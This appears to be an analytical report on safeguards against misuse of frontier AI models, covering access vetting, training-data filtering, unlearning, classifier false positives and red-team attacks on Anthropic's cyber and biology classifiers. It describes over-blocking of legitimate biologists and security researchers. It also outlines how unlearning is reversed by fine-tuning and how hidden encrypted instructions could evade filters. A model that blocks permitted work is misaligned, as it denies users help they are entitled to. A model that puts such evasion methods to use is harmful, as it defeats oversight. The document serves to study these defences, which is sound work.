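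Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Glasswing had already included foreign ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It also says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible for Specialized Access, in the US and abroad.

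For some people, the only drawback is a delay. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Anthropic's safeguards interrupted security work and how approval came a few days after the application. Biologists waited longer. In August, Anthropic offered verified heads of academic laboratories a discounted plan (*Expanding support for scientists*), but those working in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models for that work.

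Carter and Butchello respond by proposing flexible criteria and having a person, rather than an automated check, assess unusual cases. They add that a hosted model can reach more people than a published one, because users don't need the hardware or expertise to run it. This is a good reply for specialised biological tools, which many laboratories would struggle to run, but a weaker one for a security researcher whose application fails.

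### Who decides

Vetting gives a few companies the power to decide who can use the most capable systems. Shevlane replies that structured access doesn't require this, since a developer could hand the decisions to another body or a government could regulate them. OpenAI says that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves, and it wants to replace individual judgments with objective criteria and automated checks.

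So far the companies have kept most of the power over who gets access. OpenAI writes its own criteria, and the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that it emphasised democratic access but required a separate application for its best security tools. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but the programme's rules contain no mention of an appeal to anyone outside the company.

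The US government's role in Specialized Access is a partial exception. It provides a check on Anthropic, but an electricity company outside the US would hardly see that government as neutral, since the company may need US approval to test its own defences with the best available model.

### Privacy and retention

Accountability also requires users to give up some privacy. Individuals applying to Anthropic's programme need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets the company ask ordinary Claude users for verification in some circumstances.

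Businesses objected more to having their data retained. Security teams may need to show a model confidential code or details of flaws they haven't fixed, and a store of such material would be worth stealing. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026 after business customers complained about storage and review.

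Under this system, the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work and should still help an honest company catch a rogue employee. It gives Anthropic less protection against a dishonest customer, who would be reviewing the evidence of its own misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use zero data retention.

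## The case for removing the capability outright

Classifiers, locks and vetting all leave the dangerous capability in the developer's weights. People who favour outright removal argue that someone will eventually draw out whatever remains there, so safety should depend on the model lacking the capability.

The failures of other safeguards strongly support removing the capability. Researchers have undone refusal training, password locks and SEAM's self-destructing weights with small edits or a little fine-tuning. A developer who relies on such barriers has to anticipate every way around them, including ways that nobody has invented yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites earlier work that describes safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model.

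Siddiqui and colleagues make this argument in a February 2026 position paper. They want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means training a model to follow human intentions and values, and it depends on context, because advice that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit would apply regardless of the user's stated reason. For example, no explanation would get a user detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

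One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would withhold harmful guidance by itself. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that developers need a backstop for when alignment fails. They also suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss attributed to alignment, and they cite needless refusals as a sign of this. This conjecture is hard to test because developers usually train for both goals at once.

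They don't think removal is enough on its own and recommend combining it with safeguards on the model's behaviour and on the deployed system. But they consider control of the training data the most robust defence for open-weight models, where users can strip out the other safeguards.

### Filtering the training data

The most thorough test of this defence is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on dual-use biology and some without. Training used 550 billion tokens per model, the last 50 billion from a smaller, higher-quality collection with extra specialist material.

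They first had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to the WMDP questions. A simple program then searched the training text for those terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed this check and stayed in. What happened to the others depended on the filter:

- The strong filter deleted every document that the word list caught. This removed 8.42 percent of documents from the main training text and 9.36 percent from the final collection.
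- The weak filter treated the main text the same way. In the final collection, it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier trained on examples that experts had labelled, and deleted only those that the classifier judged dangerous. This removed 4.96 percent.

The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged in the final collection, which suggests how much harmless biology the strong filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. The whole filtering process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

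The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including MMLU without its biology sections. On the fill-in-the-blank version of the WMDP biology questions, they scored no better than chance. Filtering was less effective on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when a dangerous subject comes up, lowered those scores further. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general test-taking tricks explain some of the remaining multiple-choice success.

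#### Fine-tuning attacks

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text, from the same documents they had used to build the word list. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected only by methods applied after training. Such methods, including earlier attempts at tamper-resistant training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

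Harmless fine-tuning showed the same difference. After training on Wikipedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered their biology knowledge, while the filtered models recovered none. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out, since articles on other subjects could restore only knowledge the models already contained.

Ten thousand steps is still a modest attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. But much of that money went to expert-written questions, and the attack used only the documents. A real attacker would need more dangerous material than these proxy documents, and nobody knows how much harder that would be to assemble or how well it would work.

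#### Supplying the missing facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge through the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it interfered with the model's use of the subject regardless of where the facts came from. Filtering and circuit breaking together also resisted the other attacks better than either did alone. However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

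This makes filtering look weaker than it would be against many real attackers, because each question came with exactly the right passage. Someone planning an attack would have to know which papers to look for and how to combine them. But a model with a search tool could do some of that work, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test one.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering training data doesn't work for every kind of harm. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

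One suggested explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts come from a small share of the training text. It can insult someone or try to comply with a harmful request without any rare facts. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results. It implies that outright removal is much better suited to specialist knowledge than to fraud or harassment.

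The experiments covered one subject, one size of model and no chat assistants. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds evidence on scale, using medicine as the subject to remove. The researchers removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful article could lose only its sensitive parts. At 1.8 billion weights, a filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. This multiple grew with the size of the model. Because the comparison is with an unfiltered model, it doesn't show how much medicine a very large filtered model would know.

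### Erasing knowledge from a finished model

Developers have to filter the data before training, and if they later find a gap in the filter, they may have to train the model again. Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result on a finished model with a small fraction of the compute. Li and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), alongside the WMDP benchmark.

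RMU trains the model on two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one harmless. It minimises

L = |h(x_f) − c·u|² + α |h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)|²

averaged over the tokens in each collection. Here h(x_f) is the model's activations at a chosen layer when it reads dangerous text, and h(x_r) is its activations on harmless text. u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. h₀ is the original model's activations, and α sets the balance between the two goals.

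The first term of RMU's loss replaces the model's activations on dangerous text with meaningless ones that later layers can't use. The second keeps the activations on other text as they were. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, not far above guessing.

But RMU can meet its training objective without erasing any facts. It adjusts only a few layers, and scrambling the activations at one of them is enough to satisfy the first term of that objective. The knowledge could still be elsewhere in the weights, and someone could recover it by repairing the damage.

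#### How much comes back

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) showed that unlearning can leave hazardous knowledge in a model. Łucki and colleagues took a model treated with the unlearning method RMU and fine-tuned it on ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, and most of the hazardous ability returned. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have survived. Removing certain directions from the model's activations also restored most of the ability, without any training. Adapted jailbreak prompts worked too, although earlier tests had suggested that jailbreaks were ineffective against unlearning.

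Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject itself is harder to interpret, because the model might be learning the facts again rather than recovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to separate the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They used collections of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which various events happened. The procedure had three steps:

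1. Apply unlearning to all the facts.
2. Fine-tune the model on some of them.
3. Test it on the others.

Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another. So if fine-tuning a model on some of the unlearned answers also brings back others, the model must still have had them. For facts learned in the original training, fine-tuning recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. A model that once scored 80 percent would return to about 70 percent. The unlearning methods tested included RMU.

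Deeb and Roger also found that facts added through recent fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from the original training. A researcher who tests a removal method by teaching a model invented facts and then erasing them may therefore overestimate how well the method works.

#### Newer methods

Later unlearning methods have had similar trouble. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that token filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

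A more promising approach is to apply unlearning first and then rebuild the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of a copy of an unlearned model, then trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The noise destroys much of the unwanted ability still hidden in the weights, and the copy has little opportunity to relearn it because the unlearned model no longer shows it. In small experiments on language and arithmetic, the rebuilt model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60 to 80 percent as much computing.

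That is a lot of compute for a method meant to avoid retraining, though it requires far less labelled text than filtering does. It also suggests why methods that use less compute fail. Small adjustments can change how a model uses its knowledge, but removing the knowledge seems to require rebuilding a substantial part of the model.

### Partial removal in Claude models

Anthropic has tried a milder version of removal in a publicly available model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not explain how. The aim was presumably to hold back hacking skills while the model improved at ordinary programming.

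Opus 4.7 improved at advanced software engineering, according to Anthropic, while its cyber scores barely changed. The figures below were measured without safeguards. Those for Opus 4.6 come from *Opus 4.7 Part 1* by the commentator thezvi, and the rest come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 74% | 73% | 79% | 83% |
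| Firefox: trials with a full working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

This is what a successful reduction would look like, but it's weak evidence that one took place. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment. One result also points the other way. Opus 4.6 got partway to a Firefox exploit in 22.8 percent of trials, and Opus 4.7 did so in at least 35 percent. (The published figures for Opus 4.7 disagree, and thezvi gives 45.2 percent.)

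The request safeguards had a much clearer effect. With them on, Opus 4.7 reproduced only 7.1 percent of the CyberGym flaws and made no progress on Firefox. Anthropic still relied on these safeguards to keep the public from using the capabilities that remained after training.

#### Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training

Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, by not deliberately training it on cybersecurity tasks. This is a much weaker measure than data filtering, because the model could still learn about security from its general training text. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic described the model's relative weakness at writing exploits as an intended result of this choice.

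Anthropic's system card compares Opus 5 with the previous Opus model and with Mythos 5, all without safeguards. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack with many dependent stages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
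| Firefox: trials with a full working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

(The 61.5 percent given for Opus 4.8 on OSS-Fuzz in the earlier comparison of fallback models is its failure rate, according to Anthropic's card for that model.)

Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at exploiting them, which is the pattern a defender would want. It's hard to credit this to Opus 5's lack of deliberate cyber training, since the two models may differ in many other ways. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is also discouraging, because exploitation improved sharply even without that training. Opus 5 completed 99 exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8, and was about six times as likely to complete one for Firefox.

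Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvements in capability. Results from Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, support that explanation. Anthropic did not optimise either model for cyber tasks, yet Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and was far behind Opus 5, apparently because it is less capable overall.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 in simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 completed one attack from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. In a better-defended network that no model had fully broken into, it got to step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model. The networks had no active defenders, and Opus 5 was less consistent than the Mythos models in the later stages. Even so, the institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had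 access.

Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5 nearly the same request safeguards as Fable 5. The gap between Opus 5 and Anthropic's strongest models has since widened again, and the company reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Leaving out targeted training may keep a model behind the frontier for a while, but on this evidence it doesn't prevent the model from gaining the capability.

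### What removal costs legitimate users

The most obvious objection to removal is that it takes the capability away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. The token-filtering experiment removed medical knowledge, so an assistant built that way would be a poor choice for a hospital. The researchers chose medicine as a convenient stand-in, and a developer would choose a narrower target. But the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* was aimed at dangerous biology and still deleted a lot of harmless biology.

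A developer could use GRAM or a separate training run to give vetted users a second version of the model that has the knowledge, but someone could steal that version. Removal provides its full security benefit only if nobody keeps an unfiltered copy.

In cybersecurity, removal would also take tools away from defenders. Anthropic lets every Opus 5 user search source code for vulnerabilities, as it later did with Fable 5.1. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers without the source code are more likely to need. The two tasks draw on much the same knowledge, so a data filter probably couldn't have allowed one and prevented the other, though a request gate might.

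### Whether the dangerous part comes out cleanly

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem for data filtering. It also raises the possibility that a model could develop dangerous capabilities from training data that a filter correctly approved as harmless. Opus 5's progress suggests that something like this already happens in cybersecurity, where much of the ability to write exploits seems to come from general skill.

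Biology may be easier, since some of the dangerous knowledge consists of facts found in relatively few documents. But a filter has to catch almost all of those documents. Siddiqui and colleagues note that researchers still can't reliably trace a capability to the training examples that produced it. Filtering may be harder for larger models, because they can learn more from the few examples it misses. The token-filtering results are encouraging on this point, though the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading models.

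A strong enough model might also look up the missing knowledge or work it out from harmless facts, and Siddiqui and colleagues accept the second possibility. But they don't think removal has to stop an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights, because making the capability harder to recover would defeat most realistic attackers.

This reply is convincing for open-weight biology models. An attacker would have to find the right material and either retrain the model or supply the facts, and the developer has few other ways to make misuse harder after release. The benefit is smaller for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because request gates and vetting already make misuse harder there without taking the knowledge away from the researchers who need it.

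## Can harmful use be told apart from benign use?

A request gate works only if it can recognise harmful use, and the wording of a request often doesn't contain enough information for that. Suppose a volunteer who maintains an image viewer asks a model whether a damaged file could crash the code that opens images. The answer would show her where to add a check, but it would also show an attacker where the program is weak. Anthropic's rule, which allows searches of source code but not of compiled programs, is only a rough guide to who is asking, since anyone can download the source code of an open-source program.

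Medicine has similar cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning a poisoning. Harmful and benign uses are even harder to tell apart with live vaccines, because their makers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

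Many requests are easy to judge. Someone who wants help understanding a blood test is almost certainly harmless, and someone who wants a chain of working exploits is asking for something dangerous. Requests between these extremes are harder to judge, and many professionals' daily work involves them.

### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

If harmful sessions are rare, most of the sessions that even a very accurate classifier flags will be benign. Suppose a model handles 10 million sessions and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful sessions and 9,999,000 benign ones. The table shows the results for a classifier that catches 99 percent of the harmful sessions, at two false-positive rates.

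| | 1% of benign sessions flagged | 0.05% of benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions stopped | 990 | 990 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 10 |
| Benign sessions downgraded | 99,990 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions that are harmful | 1% | 17% |

At the higher rate, the classifier downgrades about 100 benign sessions for every harmful one it stops. At the lower rate, it downgrades about five. The general formula is

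share of flags that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, f would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, roughly the same as the share of harmful sessions.

The final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* came close to the 0.05 percent rate, but only for a narrow set of weapons. A classifier for all of cybersecurity or biology has to handle far more borderline requests.

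### What theory rules out

Two theoretical papers argue that better engineering can't remove these errors entirely. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with a developer who wants to block any program that behaves like malware. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly sort every possible program by whether its behaviour is allowed. Roughly, this is because a program could run a long calculation and misbehave only once the calculation finishes. A perfect checker would have to determine whether that ever happens, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

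The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also allows for a checker that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a checker would block some harmless ones.

#### Judging an answer by its meaning

Glukhov and colleagues' second result does apply to answers of limited length. It concerns a filter that sees only the model's answer and judges it by its meaning. They make three assumptions:

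- The model can follow an instruction to rewrite its answer using a reversible transformation g, such as a cipher.
- If an answer x is forbidden, the rewritten answer g(x) is forbidden too, as long as the user can reverse the transformation.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the rules allow some answers and forbid others. Pair equal numbers of allowed and forbidden answers, and let g turn each forbidden answer into its allowed partner. Any of those allowed answers might now be a forbidden one transformed by g, so under the second assumption the filter must forbid it. This contradicts the rules allowing it, so the only consistent rules are to allow everything or to forbid everything.

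This standard is so strict that it forbids a weather forecast because it might be a coded recipe. To decode the forecast, the user would usually need a codebook that already contained the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a real attacker would use a more general method, such as encryption. A filter could block text it can't decode, but that would also block some legitimate work.

The proof doesn't cover filters that judge the prompt and the answer together, or methods that read the model's internal activations. Anthropic now uses both. Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees to be hard to establish for activation-based methods. They recommend treating the whole problem as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

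#### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that read the prompt. They assume the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. This is realistic, since a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. They also assume that innocent prompts vary widely and that the filter must let nearly all of them through.

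Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve. The puzzle they use is to calculate

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a random number smaller than n, t sets the difficulty, and "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r over and over, t times, and extra processors don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications for an n of ordinary cryptographic size.

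The proof then goes as follows:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key.
2. Writing any prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording. The attacker lets the puzzle and the encrypted instruction, which look like random numbers, determine those choices. The result reads like an innocent prompt.
3. The model works out the choices from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.
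4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell this prompt from an innocent one, it would have broken the puzzle, which the proof assumes is impossible.

So no fast external filter can protect this model. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, because its makers would have to build it to look for hidden puzzles, but they say contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical curiosity. Their argument is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it doesn't help estimate how often a real filter would fail.

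Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. In their proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter can solve, so it can be detected only from the answer's effects in the world. The result matters for advice with obscure consequences, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. It doesn't apply to harm that is easy to recognise, because a filter for that harm is easy to build.

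Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. Their theorems don't rule out a probe on the activations, because it has some access. Both papers are also about disguised requests, and the captopril question isn't disguised. Its text doesn't reveal who is asking or why, so even a filter with unlimited computing power couldn't determine either from it.

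### The safety margin

Classifiers block some benign requests and miss some harmful ones, so a developer has to choose which mistake to risk. Anthropic prefers to block too much. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. The classifiers are also meant to block ambiguous requests, which could serve attack or defence, and clearly harmful ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

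Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which let it release the model while still refining the classifiers. In biology, it estimated that the alternative would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that barely gets past the classifier tends to unlock only material that was probably harmless.

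A simple cost comparison shows when a margin makes sense. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request, and B the cost of downgrading a benign one. Blocking is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)B

If H is a million times B, a developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Anthropic doesn't publish numbers like these, but it reasons similarly when it says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

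This argument would justify blocking almost anything if H were large enough. To avoid that, H should include only the extra damage that the stronger model makes possible. B should include the research that doesn't get done, which is much harder to see than a user's annoyance.

### False positives in deployed models

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a fallback. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes harmful requests and professional requests that Anthropic meant to redirect. It is also an average over all users. The launch version blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist might have triggered a fallback with nearly every question about her work, while a novelist might never have seen one.

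Anthropic changed its safeguards several times over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change | Effect on benign use |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | Fable 5 | New cyber classifier, aimed at a reported bypass | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | Searches of source code for vulnerabilities allowed, no fallback for biology | Fewer cyber fallbacks than Fable 5 |
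| August 7 | Fable 5 | New rules and training data for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | Searches of source code allowed, more precise cyber classifier | 60% fewer cyber false positives |

Anthropic could give Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards because it considers the model less dangerous in that field, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 became the substitute model for Fable 5's biology requests, while flagged cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8.

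#### What the 85 percent covers

When Anthropic announced the August revision, it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85 percent across its products. Its September version of the claim covers only benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower claim better fits the revision, which mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework, as well as doctors and nurses doing clinical work.

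Professional research remained blocked. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* advises biologists against using the model for such work, yet it also lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use biology and so doesn't count a blocked virologist as a mistake. From the virologist's point of view, the safeguard has still wrongly blocked a benign use.

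#### What the 60 percent covers

The cyber figure for Fable 5.1 also depends partly on what counts as a mistake. Anthropic says the drop came partly from allowing users to search for vulnerabilities. This policy change would have reduced the number of blocked defenders even if the classifier had become no better at telling them from attackers. The company also says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, should see around 60 percent fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Those safeguards included the July classifier, so some of the improvement may only have reversed the increase in July.

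Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's original launch. In a sample of cyber-related traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer sessions than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks. If it keeps widening the margin as models become more capable, each stronger model will need a more precise classifier to keep false positives from rising.

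These false positives come mostly from the separate classifiers. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics.

Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields for Fable 5.2, released in November, but still relied on vetting rather than a better classifier to decide the hardest cases.

### Complaints from biologists and security researchers

Many early complaints were about requests that had no plausible connection to an attack. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease) without handing over to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays reports of fallbacks on a user's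 first message. Its headline is misleading because the 5 percent covers all fallbacks, not just those on greetings. But the classifiers also check stored memories, files and search results, so something the user didn't type can trigger a fallback on an innocent message.

Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had redirected his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These are defensive tasks, which suggests that the classifier was responding more to the subject of cybersecurity than to any sign of an attack. Joseph Perla, a company founder, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

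The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the decision to launch anyway. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos, so without the launch, users would have had Opus all of the time instead of being sent to it 5 percent of the time. He also wants Anthropic to reduce that rate to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent.

This is convincing for most users, who gained a better model and lost very little. A biologist gained much less, because at launch she was using Opus for nearly all her professional questions anyway. Her complaint is also harder to resolve than the one about prions, because better classifier rules can't establish who she is.

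### How much harm gets through

None of these reductions shows how much harmful use the safeguards miss. A developer could eliminate false positives by switching the classifier off, or reduce them by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose that, in the example of 10 million sessions, raising the score cut the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.05 percent and the share of harmful sessions caught from 99 to 90 percent. The developer would downgrade 95 percent fewer benign sessions, but would miss 100 harmful sessions instead of 10.

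In Anthropic's tests, the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked less defensive coding than those on Fable 5.1, but they also missed some of the prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs.

Anthropic reported that the classifiers in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards got the top score on a test set of harmful requests and blocked less defensive work than before. This is good evidence that they didn't reduce false positives by letting obvious attacks through. But a test on which they already get the top score can't show whether they have become slightly weaker. In the test of defensive work, a language model judged from the sessions alone whether the work was defensive, so it could have counted an attacker with a convincing cover story as a defender.

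The evidence on biology is thinner. Anthropic says it verified that the revised classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic also says the classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows a narrower safety margin. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

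Harmful sessions that a classifier misses are also hard to count once a model is in use. A developer can review the sessions that the classifier flagged, but the missed ones are mixed in with all the benign sessions that passed. In the original example, the classifier passed about 9.9 million sessions, 10 of them harmful. If reviewers checked 10,000 of the passed sessions at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one harmful session. Searching retained traffic for suspicious patterns should improve those odds, but only for kinds of misuse that the developer knows to look for.

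## Do request gates hold against determined attackers?

Checking live traffic rarely reveals the harmful sessions a gate has missed, so developers also pay people to attack the gate. Fable 5's cyber safeguards have done well in these tests. Skilled testers found narrow ways past them, often after days of work, but no published test has produced a universal jailbreak that works on long tasks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

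Anthropic worries more about universal jailbreaks than about task-specific ones, because a universal jailbreak lets attackers cause harm on a larger scale without finding a new jailbreak for each task.

Suppose getting one exploit past the gate takes 40 hours of skilled work, and an attacker wants exploits for 50 different flaws. With narrow jailbreaks, that would take 50 × 40 = 2,000 hours, and each new attempt could alert the developer. A universal jailbreak that took 400 hours to find would save time from the eleventh flaw onwards. The attacker could also post it online for people who couldn't have found it themselves.

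Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect, and it plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Several days is not long for a well-funded attacker, so the plan depends heavily on Anthropic noticing a successful attack and fixing the classifiers.

### Attacks on Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic wrote realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, creating ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so a failure would probably come from the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Most of the testing before the June 2026 launch used these tasks.

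| Attacker | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single offensive questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a malicious task, but no reliable full-length success |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
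| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on another technique | Some answers to single questions, no universal jailbreak |

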